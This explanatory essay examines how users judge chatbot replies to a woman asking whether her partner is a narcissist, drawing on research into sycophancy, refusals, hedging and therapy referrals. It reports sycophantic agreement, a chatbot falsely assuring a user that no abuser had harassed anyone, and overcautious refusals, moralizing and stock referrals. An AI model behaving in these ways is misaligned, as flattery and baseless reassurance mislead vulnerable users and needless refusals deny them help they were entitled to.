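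This should discourage a developer who hopes to make reply A safe with a line of small print. A user could know that the chatbot flatters everyone, trust it a little less, and still leave more convinced that the label is right. But the experiment tested a general banner and measured what people believed about themselves. A sentence in the reply itself, such as "I can't know from here whether he has a personality disorder", may work better because it addresses the exact claim the user is asking about.

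More agreement also seems to stop helping past a certain point. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people conflicts from work or private life, with AI replies at five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. Affirmative replies gave limited, polite support, sycophantic ones took the user's side and praised them, and hyper-sycophantic ones glorified them. Trust and perceived competence rose with the amount of validation and then fell.

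Reply D would probably count as affirmative and reply B as neutral. Reply A is harder to classify because it sides firmly with the woman but doesn't flatter her. If people distrust replies at the top of the scale because the praise is absurd, they might not distrust reply A, but they might if the reason is that the assistant seems ready to agree with anyone. Participants also read about conflicts supplied by the researchers, and people may be less alert to flattery when the quarrel is their own.

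### Users who distrust constant agreement

Outside the laboratory, many people have noticed the flattery and dislike it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. They searched for words related to sycophancy and analyzed what people wrote.

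Users often complained that a chatbot's agreement means little when it is automatic. One user said ChatGPT told them they were correct every time they objected, even when they were wrong, so they could no longer trust its assessments. A participant in the experiment on online discussions reacted similarly when a chatbot switched to their opinion after a single question. A user who asks such an assistant whether her partner is a narcissist learns very little from a "yes", and she may realize this.

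Some users tested ChatGPT by giving it bad ideas to see whether it would object, asking other chatbots the same question, or posing as somebody else. One described themselves as irrational, unstable and hostile, and ChatGPT accepted the description. Anyone who has received a confirming reply could run a similar test by telling the story as the absent person might tell it. If the assistant then diagnoses the user, its first diagnosis meant little.

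Others told ChatGPT to challenge them, phrased their questions to hide the answer they hoped for, switched to another chatbot, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. People who leave no longer click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so ratings from current users probably make agreement look somewhat more popular than it is.

But the same forum also contained a lot of praise. By a rough count of emotional words, about 9.5% of the discussion was negative about sycophancy and related behavior and about 10% was positive. Those figures are too crude to show which side is larger, since counting words can mix up users who liked the flattery with users who were glad it was gone. Some users said that validating replies had helped them recognize patterns of abuse, and others said the replies had helped them through a mental health crisis. Users who felt this way were often dealing with trauma or a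 difficult relationship, or had few people to talk to. The same is true of many people who would ask the woman's question.

Two users disagreed about an article on a woman who was going through a divorce and found ChatGPT helpful as a therapist, although it only flattered and never challenged her. One found this worrying, while the other replied that it seemed to be what she needed and that outsiders didn't know what she was going through. Both could be right, because someone can need support during a divorce and still get a distorted picture of the marriage.

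In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for health and relationship advice and found the same division. One participant called chatbots "pandering", another called them "too pro-me", and a third complained that they act like a "yes man". A fourth feared that people who only hear what they want to hear will never question their own behavior. Others valued having their emotions validated, often because they had nobody else who would understand.

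The two groups overlap. The participants who complained of pandering and of a "yes man" also valued chatbots as an affirming place to vent. The one who found them "too pro-me" had valued an outside view of a conflict. With so few participants, this is only suggestive, but it makes sense because a person may want sympathy on the evening of a quarrel and an honest opinion the next morning, and an assistant that always agrees can offer only the sympathy.

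### Does liking an answer show that it helped?

It is reasonable to take users' preferences seriously. Users know things about their lives that no researcher can measure, and feeling understood has value in itself, especially for a woman whose relatives have told her for years that she exaggerates. If she dislikes an answer, she may also leave the conversation before she reaches the part about the helpline. The women who told Marsden and colleagues that the word "narcissist" had helped were looking back on their therapy, and their judgment counts for more than a rating given seconds after reading a reply.

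However, a rating given on the spot is a poor guide to whether a conversation harmed the user. Sharma and colleagues also searched the feedback sample for signs that harm had actually occurred. Ratings were well below the baseline in conversations where users had acted against their own values or adopted judgments that were not their own. Users expressed regret in many of these conversations, for example after sending a message Claude had drafted and feeling that "it wasn't me". But ratings stayed above the baseline where users had come to believe something false.

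A wrong label is more like the false belief than the regretted message. A woman who sends a cruel text that Claude wrote may realize within the hour that it was a mistake. If Claude wrongly tells her that her partner has a personality disorder, she may never find out, because she can interpret almost anything he does as confirmation, even reading an apology as manipulation or silence as punishment. She could go on rating the answer as helpful for years.

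The three-week experiment shows a similar gap on a smaller scale. After each session, people who used the agreeable assistant found the conversation more helpful, felt better and were more inclined to act on the advice than people who used the neutral one. By the end, the agreeable assistant's users were slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference may be smaller still in ordinary use, because the researchers chose topics in which users were considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship.

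Ibrahim and colleagues ran a further experiment with 1,099 people who had quarreled with someone. After a single conversation, those who had used the agreeable assistant blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no less willing to see the other side. This is mildly reassuring about agreement in general, but less so about reply A, which makes a damaging claim about the other person outright.

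Outcomes that researchers treat as harmful may not be harmful for every user. Being less willing to apologize is a bad result for someone who has treated a friend badly, but a woman who apologizes every time her partner mocks her, hoping to end the silence, might be better off apologizing less. In her case, the drop in willingness to repair that Cheng and colleagues measured could be a sign that the assistant had helped. Researchers running an experiment on labels would have to find out what was happening in the relationship before counting either reaction as a success.

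A user's approval can also disappear once they learn that the chatbot responds the same way to everyone. One of the ChatGPT users whose posts Noshin and colleagues studied had been sure that a project would succeed because the chatbot encouraged it. When the user realized that it encouraged everyone, they lost their confidence and their will to continue. A woman who relies on reply A could react the same way if she sees the assistant call a friend's ordinary boyfriend a narcissist too. She would then have reason to doubt the diagnosis, and she might start to doubt that the mocking was as bad as she thought.

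## When does a careful answer come across as evasive?

A user who calls a reply evasive may be objecting to an open refusal, a hedge, or a substitution. In an open refusal, the assistant says it won't do what she asked, as in "I can't diagnose anyone." In a hedge, it answers but commits to less, as in "this could be part of a controlling pattern." In a substitution, it answers a different question without telling her. *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022) lists psychologists' names for versions of substitution, including "dodging," which means answering a related question that nobody asked, and "deflecting," which means answering with a question of one's own.

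Reply B is mostly an open refusal, with a suggestion to see a therapist instead of an answer. Reply C answers a different question. The woman asked what her partner is, and the reply is about whether she has considered his feelings. Because reply C contains no refusal, she may find it harder to object to than reply B, even if it bothers her more.

Reply D contains a little of all three. It openly declines the diagnosis, hedges about control, and ends with a question about whether she is afraid. But she can see it doing each of these things, and she knows which part of her question is still unanswered and why. The refusal experiments give some reason to doubt that users reward that kind of openness.

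### What a refusal costs

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the United States rate chatbot replies to ordinary questions that somebody might misuse, such as "How do vaccines work?" or a request for classic jokes. Each participant used four chatbots and put two questions to each, once in the role of someone with an innocent reason for asking (a medical student with an assignment) and once in the role of someone with a harmful one (a speaker who wants to mislead people about vaccines). That produced 3,840 ratings. The researchers had prepared five kinds of reply:

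- A direct refusal declines and stops there.
- An explained refusal declines and gives a reason.
- A redirection declines and offers related information.
- Partial compliance talks about the topic in general terms, is deliberately vague, and never mentions that it is holding anything back.
- Full compliance answers the question.

Participants rated the replies on seven-point scales. The table gives the average ratings implied by the researchers' estimates. Higher ratings are better except in the last column.

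| Kind of reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Explained refusal | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

A direct refusal lowered satisfaction by about 3.5 points, and partial compliance lowered it by 1.4. Partial compliance may have bothered people less because they learned something about the topic and because they never read an explicit refusal. The experiment changed both things at once, so we can't tell which mattered more. The information probably mattered a lot, since a general answer to "How do vaccines work?" is most of what anybody wants to know. Ratings depended mainly on whether the reply matched what participants expected to be told, and their assigned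 reason for asking made almost no difference.

Oddly, participants rated a deliberately vague reply as slightly more transparent than one that openly refused and explained why. Presumably they didn't notice what was missing, because nothing in the reply pointed to it. So a developer who copied the best-rated refusal would be copying a concealed one. Reply C also conceals its refusal, and a user who doesn't notice the switch might rate it quite highly.

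Reply D is specific about the acts and admits what it leaves out, so it is not partial compliance in this sense. Redirection and explained refusal are also open about what they leave out, and both did much worse than partial compliance. But they decline before offering anything, while reply D discusses the phone and the mocking first. None of the five is a close match, and reply D's results could plausibly fall anywhere between those of explained refusal and partial compliance.

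A vague answer would also help the woman less than it helped these participants. General information about vaccines answers a question about vaccines, but three paragraphs about what narcissism is would not help her with her partner.

Participants in that study saw each kind of refusal only once, but a user with a long story may get the same refusal repeatedly. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied repeated refusals. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 factual questions about subjects such as health, law and finance, each with a prewritten AI reply, and asked them to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. About half of the answers were true and half were false. Most participants got either two or four refusals among the 18 replies. Some saw only a statement that the AI was unable to answer. Others also saw a reason, either that it couldn't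 find enough relevant information or that the information conflicted.

Explaining refusals raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when participants saw two of them, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when they saw four, a rise small enough to be due to chance. Four refusals in 18 questions isn't many, so explanations seem to lose their effect quickly. Repeated wording may be the cause, rather than the number of refusals, because there were only two stock reasons and participants who got four explained refusals read each reason twice.

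Either explanation would be bad for an assistant that relies on a fixed sentence. Suppose the woman describes one incident after another and asks each time whether it was narcissistic. "I can't diagnose anyone, because I only have your side" is a good reason the first time, but by the fifth time it seems automatic.

Even the best result, 1.91, is close to the bottom of the scale. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. When a system sometimes refused, they found its other answers no more accurate than those of a system that always answered. Nothing in this experiment suggests that declining to diagnose the partner will make the assistant's remarks about the phone more believable.

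Nahar and colleagues also measured "need for cognitive closure", or how much a person wants definite answers and dislikes ambiguity. People with a high need for closure rated refusing systems worse overall and were worse at telling true answers from false ones. The researchers treated this need as a stable trait, but someone whose partner hasn't spoken to her for three days may badly want a definite answer, whatever her usual temperament.

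### What changes when the question is about a person

The questions in both experiments had answers that participants could reasonably expect a chatbot to know. But nobody can tell from three sentences whether a man has a personality disorder. Users who realize this should find the refusal easier to accept, but some may not realize it. If the same assistant has just confidently explained a user's tax return and her child's rash, she has no obvious reason to think that questions about her partner are harder to answer.

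Other differences probably make a refusal feel worse when a woman asks whether her partner is a narcissist or an abuser. She may suspect that the chatbot thinks she is exaggerating, or that she shouldn't have asked, whereas a refusal to explain vaccines is unlikely to make anyone feel accused. Unlike most participants in these experiments, she also already has an opinion, so she may take a refusal for disagreement.

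Some of her annoyance would also be fair, because in reply B the assistant could have commented on the acts, even though it can't supply the diagnosis.

The reason an assistant gives can also decide who takes the blame for the refusal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sort refusals by where they place responsibility. A refusal based on inability places it with the speaker, one based on rules places it with an outside authority, and one based on ethics places it with the person who asked. In the woman's case, the assistant could decline the same diagnosis in each of these ways:

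- "I can't tell that from what you've described" points to a limit on what the assistant knows.
- "My guidelines don't let me diagnose people" points to the company.
- "It wouldn't be fair to label someone who isn't here to defend himself" points to her.

The moral principle in the last version is fine, but the wording implies that the woman was about to treat her partner unfairly, which is a strange thing to tell someone who has just described being humiliated in front of her friends.

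Li and colleagues gave 200 harmful requests to 16 models. The models declined in 77% of cases, and they justified 70% of those refusals by saying that the request was harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. They gave no reason in 23% of refusals, cited rules in 6% and said they were unable to comply in 1%. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, and those from early 2026 did so in 0 to 4%.

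Some expressions of concern also implied a judgment. When a user asked where to stab someone to do the most damage, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were thinking about harming others. That reply to an alarming request is defensible, but it treats the request as a sign of a mental health problem. Li and colleagues think such sympathy may provoke people more than it soothes them.

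These percentages are very weak evidence of how often an assistant would blame the woman. Moral language suits a question about stabbing, and the researchers studied what models wrote, not how anyone felt about it. The classification still applies here, as does the concern that a model that has learned to refuse in moral terms may use the same tone when a request only slightly resembles one it should decline. The models adjusted to context, but not completely. About 40% of their refusals of requests concerning suicide or self-harm still presented the request as wrong.

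### Do people dislike doubt, or the motive they see behind it?

Research on human advisers suggests that people accept some ways of expressing uncertainty but not others. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants forecast uncertain events after receiving advice, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind advisers who gave a range of outcomes, stated a probability, or said that one outcome was more likely than another.

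When participants had to choose between advisers, most leaned toward the one who included some uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's research summary *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. The exception was that people disliked it when an adviser who otherwise seemed confident said "probably". In all but one of a later set of studies by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), participants were also at least slightly more likely to adopt an adviser's forecast over their own when it came with a confidence interval, a range that shows how far off the estimate might be.

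The difference seems to be that "I'm not sure" describes the adviser, while a range or a probability describes the situation. An adviser who says that a price will probably end up between 40 and 60 dollars has done some work and shared the result. By that standard, "I'm not sure whether he's a narcissist" is a poor way to express doubt. "Jealousy would explain the phone just as well" is better because it gives the woman another possible explanation. Reply D's "this could be part of a controlling pattern" is harder to judge. It's informative, but it follows two firm sentences, and a reader might react to it as participants did to that stray "probably".

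Forecasting is an easy test of whether people tolerate uncertain advice, because everyone accepts that the future is uncertain. The woman's partner, however, either has the disorder or doesn't, and she may assume that an adviser who knew enough could tell her which. An uncertain forecast also still gives people a prediction, whereas an assistant that declines the label hasn't given her even a tentative judgment.

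In 11 experiments with 4,383 participants, Silver and Shaw studied how observers judge someone who declines to take a side on a contentious moral or political issue. Observers usually guessed that the person secretly disagreed with whoever was listening. In one experiment, participants rated a businessman's trustworthiness at 3.48 on a seven-point scale when he told an audience that he couldn't take a side on whether football players should kneel during the national anthem, and at 5.39 when he openly opposed his audience. In another, participants chose a partner for a game played for real money, and about 61% picked someone who had disagreed with them about guns over someone who had declined to give a view.

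Newer research has reached a somewhat milder conclusion. Kelly (2026), in *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds*, reports on 11 North American studies in which people judged someone who claimed neutrality on a controversial issue to be roughly as immoral as an opponent, but no worse.

Silver and Shaw tried to find out what makes neutrality look bad. In one experiment, a new acquaintance at a gathering declined to take a side on gun control and gave one of several reasons, or none.

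| What the acquaintance did | Trust (1–7) | Seemed informed (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Openly disagreed with the group | 5.29 | 4.19 |
| Declined, citing a lack of knowledge | 5.04 | 2.79 |
| Declined, seeing good arguments on both sides | 4.97 | 4.69 |
| Declined, citing a habit of avoiding politics with friends | 4.80 | 4.10 |
| Declined without a reason | 4.46 | 4.33 |

Pleading ignorance recovered most of the lost trust but made the speaker look uninformed. An assistant that says "I can't know from here" could also look uninformed, though perhaps less so. The acquaintance admitted to not having read up on guns, while the assistant admits to a limit that would apply to any stranger. In reply D, the assistant has also already shown that it understood what she wrote.

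The finding that seeing merit on both sides did well on both measures is only weak support for reply C. Many people accept that the gun debate has two reasonable sides, but the woman isn't asking for a debate about whether her partner should mock her. The commenters Howard and Adan studied, who despised friends for staying neutral between them and an abuser, are a better guide to how she would take the reply.

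Two further experiments tested whether the speaker's apparent motive matters. In one, a judge said he was neutral on gun control. Participants trusted him less if he was about to seek reelection (3.19) than if he was about to retire (3.86). In the other, a candidate for office wouldn't take a side on border security, and participants rated their trust in her at 3.04. If they also learned that she had privately told her husband she had always been neutral, the rating was 5.02, nearly as high as for open disagreement. Her public answer was the same in both cases. Participants had distrusted her mostly because they suspected she was hiding something to protect herself.

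A careful answer can seem evasive when it appears to protect the company behind the chatbot. PC Gamer's writer saw OpenAI's policy on break-up questions that way, and a user could easily see "I can't diagnose anyone" the same way, because it reads like a legal disclaimer and would be the same whatever she had written. A reason drawn from her own message is harder to dismiss as self-protection, because the assistant has to consider her situation to produce it. No experiment has tested this on chatbots, but it fits what Silver and Shaw found about motive.

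Cheng and colleagues left a neutral condition out of their experiments because participants tended to take neutral replies as quiet approval, whereas Silver and Shaw's participants took neutrality as quiet opposition. Both findings make sense if the reaction depends on whose behavior is being judged. People who asked Cheng's assistants about their own behavior could take the absence of blame as approval of themselves. The woman is asking about her partner's behavior, so she may take the absence of blame as approval of him. If so, the same neutral sentence could please a user who asks "Was I wrong to shout?" and offend one who asks "Is he abusive?"

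A sincere motive doesn't guarantee satisfaction. Nahar and colleagues attached entirely innocent reasons to refusals, and people still rated those refusals below 2 out of 5. The woman could believe that the assistant is being honest with her and still be annoyed that she has no answer. People seem to tolerate doubt fairly well when it comes with information, resent it when it looks self-serving, and dislike getting no answer whatever the motive.

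### When confidence looks like objectivity

Visible caution can look like self-protection, whereas a confident tone can make a chatbot seem impartial. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) followed 24 people who used AI for emotional support at least once a week. Participants kept diaries for two weeks and gave interviews, and most shared their chats, 75 transcripts in all. Some described the AI as objective and unbiased but gave little reason beyond its not being human. In the transcripts of 11 participants, the AI offered solutions in a very assertive tone, with phrases such as "the truth". Volpato and colleagues suggest that this language may have helped make the AI seem objective, but without a comparison group they couldn't test this.

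In one of their examples, a participant had cut off contact with an abusive relative and was afraid that the relative, who knew their address, would come after them. The AI assured the participant, without any basis, that it had seen many other people in this situation and that no abuser had found or harassed any of them. A hedge would have been correct and might have led to a conversation about safety, but a user who dislikes caveats could easily have preferred the reassurance.

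Still, most participants said they judged the AI's responses for themselves. Of the 24, 13 worried about misleading or unsuitable replies, and 12 worried about sycophancy, dependence or isolation. The same participant who got that false assurance suspected that chatbots comfort people because a company whose AI always opposed its users would lose customers. So users can suspect a commercial motive when a chatbot agrees with them, as well as when its caution seems evasive.

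The participants were frequent users, mostly young people in British cities, and none were taking psychiatric medication. They had already decided that AI was worth talking to, so someone trying it for the first time after a bad night may give up on it much sooner.

### Complaints about lectures and reassurance

Public complaints show what users object to when no researcher is choosing the questions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (3 March 2026) announced an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. OpenAI said users had reported that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, sometimes refused questions it could safely answer and could be overly cautious or preachy on sensitive topics. The company also conceded that the older model could feel "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about what users intended or felt. The new model was supposed to refuse less, moralize less before answering, and drop phrases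 such as "Stop. Take a breath."

OpenAI published replies from both models side by side. In one example, a user asked for help with trajectory calculations for long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant agreed to help with the physics, but it explained at length that it wouldn't help anyone hit a real target and listed some safe alternatives before giving the equations. GPT-5.3 Instant agreed and asked about the bow. The older reply contained useful material, but the user had to read an implied accusation first. An assistant that opens with everything it can't say about the woman's partner would make the same mistake, even if the rest of its reply were as good as reply D.

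In another example, a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant began by telling them that they were "not broken". OpenAI called this unnecessary and unhelpful. The reassurance answered a painful question about the user's worth that they hadn't asked, which suggested that someone had wondered about it. GPT-5.3 Instant's reply changed less than OpenAI implied. The reassurance was less direct, but the reply still opened by saying that people who struggle with dating there don't usually have something wrong with them, and later described the user's difficulty as "Not a personal failure."

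Reassurance of this kind isn't always condescending. One of Howard and Adan's commenters was relieved "to know I'm not insane", so she had evidently been afraid that she was. But the woman in the example hasn't questioned her sanity. If an assistant tells her "you're not crazy", it may comfort her or make her start to wonder whether she is.

Press coverage of the update described the same irritations in stronger terms. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less ‘cringe’ with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026) mentioned a growing number of users who found earlier versions stiff and overbearing. Digital Trends compared GPT-5.2 Instant to an overbearing mother and complained of three-paragraph disclaimers, and 9to5Mac noted that its formulaic replies had become memes. Data Phoenix wrote that users had reportedly canceled subscriptions over the model's assumptions about their state of mind, but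 gave no figures. All four outlets were covering the same announcement, so their reports are much weaker evidence than four independent sources would be.

It is hard to say whether later models fixed the problem. Li and colleagues (August 2026) found that GPT-5.3 moralized more when refusing than the older GPT-4o, which apologized more. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim, which compared GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.2 Instant on everyday questions, whereas Li and colleagues used harmful requests. Their finding suggests that a company can reduce lecturing in ordinary conversation and still have a model that lectures when it refuses.

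Taking the complaints too literally is also risky. OpenAI promised to remove unnecessary caveats, and "I can't know from here whether he has a personality disorder" is a caveat. A model that has learned to avoid caveats because users dislike them might drop that one too, leaving reply D closer to reply A. The archery user lost nothing when the disclaimers were removed, but the woman would lose the one sentence that keeps a description of her partner's behavior from turning into a diagnosis.

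Complaints show what annoys users, but they are a poor measure of how many users are annoyed. Suppose 1,000 users receive a careful answer that annoys 100 of them and satisfies the other 900. If 10 of the annoyed users and two of the satisfied ones post about it, 10 of the 12 posts are negative even though 90% of users were satisfied. Jokes make posts an even less reliable measure, because people repeat a phrase like "Stop. Take a breath." when they may never have received it from a chatbot.

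The bias can also go the other way. It's easy to write a funny post about a tedious disclaimer, but a woman who asked whether her partner was abusive, got a vague reply and concluded that it was probably her own fault has no complaint to post, because she thinks the assistant was right. And if her partner reads her phone, she is unlikely to write about it in public.

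## Why can advice to see a therapist feel like a dismissal?

Reply B declines to diagnose the woman's partner and adds that a therapist "could help you work through your concerns." This suggestion is a boilerplate referral, a stock recommendation, unsuited to the user's situation, to see a therapist or call a helpline, though many people would see it as the helpful part of the reply. Some users feel that an assistant is getting rid of them when it says this, but at least one was later glad of the advice.

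*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of these reactions. The researchers surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States, and then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the users had met a refusal themselves, so the survey relied on written scenarios condensed from 18 cases in news stories and Reddit posts. Participants rated the psychological impact of each refusal from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful).

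Users gave an average rating of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to 4, which means "neither helpful nor harmful". With samples this small, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.43 points. The standard deviations of 1.92 and 1.70 are large for a seven-point scale, so many people must have thought a refusal did real harm or good. Participants expected the long-term effects (4.07 across both groups) to be somewhat better than the short-term ones (3.49).

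These ratings cover refusals in general, so they don't measure how much a referral helped or hurt. The scenarios were also probably worse than typical refusals, because people tend to post about bad experiences. The interviews are more useful here because people explained what bothered them.

### What users disliked about referrals

One man, aged 66 or over, told a chatbot that a single drink now tired him more than a couple of drinks did when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt "infantilized", and said that he knew doctors existed and that he owned a telephone. He compared the advice to the label on a headache pill that tells people to see a doctor after three days, which he thought almost nobody does. The same objection applies to advice to see a therapist, because anyone who can ask ChatGPT about narcissism has already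 heard of therapy.

Other users had heard of therapy but couldn't get it. One said that people wouldn't turn to AI if mental health care were affordable. In *Young People and Intimate Partner Violence*, a study of support services in England, most participants could not pay for counseling, and free therapy often had a long waiting list. If the woman is in that position, she can't use anything in reply B this month.

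A third objection was that the recommended service might be unsafe. A woman who manages a disability told Tang and colleagues that she avoided 988, the US suicide and crisis line, because a call can lead to a police visit. The line had also checked her location before, which she found invasive. Crisis lines may indeed trace callers and involve the police when they believe someone is in immediate danger. She also disliked being told to take a walk outside when a chatbot refused her request, because the advice ignored her disability.

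The objection closest to "dismissal" is that a referral ends the assistant's attention. One man said that when ChatGPT would no longer talk to him, he felt he was "losing a friend". A therapist in the study thought that a bare crisis number could make people feel as though "the AI is hanging up on them". The woman has little to lose if she has written only three sentences, but a user who has spent weeks describing a marriage to the same chatbot may feel the change of tone sharply.

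The man who felt he was losing a friend was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but he later thought it "did the right thing" and wished he had listened earlier. If he had rated the response that day, his rating would have counted against the referral. He also said he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center, so he could follow the advice. Another user came to accept that the chatbot was "just a machine trying to be safe" but still felt that nobody could help him.

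### When a gentler refusal is harder to take

The woman who avoided 988 preferred open refusals to soft ones, which change the subject or include a referral in a reply that otherwise seems to carry on. She found open refusals shaming at first, but she could recognize them and tell that something she had written had set off a safeguard. Soft refusals were "camouflaged", and she felt that they polluted the voice of the chatbot that was supposed to support her. Once she learned to spot the stock phrases, she had to wonder which parts of a warm paragraph were meant for her.

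This seems to contradict the refusal experiment by Zheng and colleagues, whose participants much preferred vague replies to open refusals. But those participants saw each kind of reply only once, while she had seen them many times. She said that soft refusals can feel gentler to newcomers. She is only one person, but if her reaction is typical, a developer who tests wording on first-time users will tend to choose the version that regular users come to resent.

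She did like the soft wording of the companion app Replika, which she said tells users that it is still learning how to talk about a topic. Li and colleagues classify this blameless kind of refusal as inability.

### Why professionals still recommend referral

The professionals generally supported sending people to human care, even knowing that it could feel like abandonment, mainly because nobody can predict what a chatbot will write to a person in crisis or how that person will take it. One cited the principle of doing no harm and concluded that "the best thing is just to defer in that moment." Another stressed that a clinician can see the person and judge their mood. Therapists can also repair the damage when they have to override a client's wishes. One described clients who vow never to confide in her again after she acts on a suicide risk, and said that an existing relationship makes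 it possible to regain their trust.

The argument is strong for someone who may be about to hurt themselves, but weaker for the woman, who has described her partner's behavior and said nothing about harming herself. An assistant isn't practicing therapy when it tells her that mocking someone in public is demeaning. People who work in mental health are also likely to think well of therapy.

But they didn't defend reply B. They wanted a chatbot to explain its limits before a user becomes attached to it, much as a therapist tells new clients which disclosures she must report. They also wanted it to acknowledge the user's feelings before redirecting the user, and to suggest local services where it can. One recommended asking which of two crisis services the user would be more likely to use, because choosing reminds people that they have some control.

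A less convincing suggestion was that the chatbot should later ask whom the user had called, on the theory that people don't like to disappoint an AI they have a relationship with. That might get some people to call someone, but it would also make the chatbot's approval matter more to them, and the man who felt infantilized would surely have hated it.

### Abrupt refusal as a proposed harm

Ni and Yang (2025) introduce the term "Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm" in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*. It refers to the psychological harm a chatbot causes when its safety rules abruptly end an emotionally charged conversation, especially without any transition. The harm is "secondary" because it comes from the safeguard rather than the original trouble.

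This is still only a concept. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* is a viewpoint article with no new data. Its main example is one anonymous post on the social media platform RedNote, whose writer felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted. Ni and Yang also cite earlier research on how people use chatbots and draw a reasonable analogy to therapy, where ending treatment without a transition counts as abandonment. But the person who wrote the post was already in severe distress, and nobody knows how they would have felt if the conversation had continued. An experiment would have to vary how such conversations end and then measure distress, which raises ethical problems.

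Reply B would be a mild case at most. It is short and cold, but the woman can keep typing.

Ni and Yang also propose a staged alternative, in which the assistant validates the feeling, explains the limit, offers two to four options and helps plan the next step. The whole sequence would be far too much for a question about a boyfriend, but one of its sample questions, "What might make reaching out feel easier?", would suit almost any referral.

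### The user asked about her partner

The woman asked what was wrong with him, but reply B suggests treatment for her. She could reasonably infer that the assistant considered them both and decided she is the one with the problem. This is a hypothesis, since researchers don't seem to have asked people who complained to a chatbot about someone else how they took a referral to therapy.

Research on mental health services gives some support to the feeling of being dismissed. *'Where is the help for me here?'* reports interviews with seven British women who had survived domestic abuse and used specialist mental health services. Their partners had called them "mad", "crazy" or "nutcase", and many had come to see themselves as "the problem" before they recognized the abuse. One said her treatment was "all about me" and about changing how she thought, and that it never addressed the abusive relationships.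 Humphreys and Thiara (2003) described the same problem two decades earlier in *Mental Health and Domestic Violence*. They argued that when services concentrate on the woman's symptoms, the abuser becomes invisible and the victim gets the blame.

Some partners deliberately use the idea that someone is "crazy" against them. According to AMCHP's *Opioids, Domestic Violence, and Mental Health* (2017), 73.8% of surveyed callers to a US domestic violence hotline said a partner or ex-partner had intentionally made them feel they were going crazy. Half (50.2%) said a partner or ex-partner had threatened to report them to the authorities as "crazy" to keep them from something they needed, such as custody of their children or a protective order. VAWnet's *Mental Health and Substance Use Coercion Surveys* (2014) calls this mental health coercion. A woman who has lived through it may hear her partner's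 accusation in "a therapist could help you", and she may have a practical reason to keep therapy off her record. These figures come from people who called a hotline about abuse, so they will be much lower among everyone who asks a chatbot about a difficult partner.

The same sources also contain counterevidence. Of those hotline callers, 53.5% had gone to a counselor, doctor or similar professional in the last few years because they felt upset or depressed. Many of the seven British women initially welcomed a psychiatric diagnosis, since it explained how they felt and contradicted the partner who said they were going mad. One found it invalidating *not* to get a diagnosis, because nobody offered her any other explanation. So attention to the woman's own state isn't insulting in itself. It seems more likely to feel like a dismissal when it replaces attention to what he did, as in reply B.

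People who suggest therapy to someone close to them worry about the same implication. In *Dilemmas Families Face in Talking with Returning U.S. Military Service Members*, Wilson, Gettings and colleagues (2015) asked 80 relatives of US service members to imagine that the service member had come home with signs of depression or post-traumatic stress. The relatives struggled with how to recommend professional help without implying "you're not normal" or "you're weak". Some of the relatives had not faced such a situation, and the researchers didn't ask the service members how they would take the advice.

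Some people are grateful for this advice. *Experiences of seeking and accessing medical care among persons with major depression*, a study from China, quotes a woman who found it "heartwarming" that her parents urged her to see a doctor, even though she thought they couldn't understand her situation. A student in the same study learned that she had major depression only because friends persuaded her to go. Both were ill, and both got the advice from people who plainly cared about them and would remain in their lives.

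It also matters who gives the advice. In *Promoting favorable attitudes toward seeking counseling*, an online experiment with 250 US adults, participants read a message recommending counseling to a support group member who had asked about depressive symptoms. The message's effect on the shame readers attached to counseling depended on whether a peer, a peer counselor or a professional had written it, on how the writer framed it, and on how depressed the reader was. A chatbot doesn't fit any of those roles. Recommending counseling also answered the group member's question, which was about their own symptoms, whereas the woman asked about somebody else's behavior.

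The hypothesis is plausible, especially for a user whose partner or family has already told her that she is the unstable one. Adding "this isn't because anything is wrong with you" to the advice carries the same risk as GPT-5.2 Instant's "not broken". Saying what the therapist would be for is probably safer, such as "living with someone who goes silent for days is wearing, and some people find it easier with somebody to talk to."

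### Do people follow the advice?

A developer might accept some hurt feelings if referrals led people to get help. The evidence on whether they do is discouraging, but most of it concerns mental health crises, and the woman hasn't described one.

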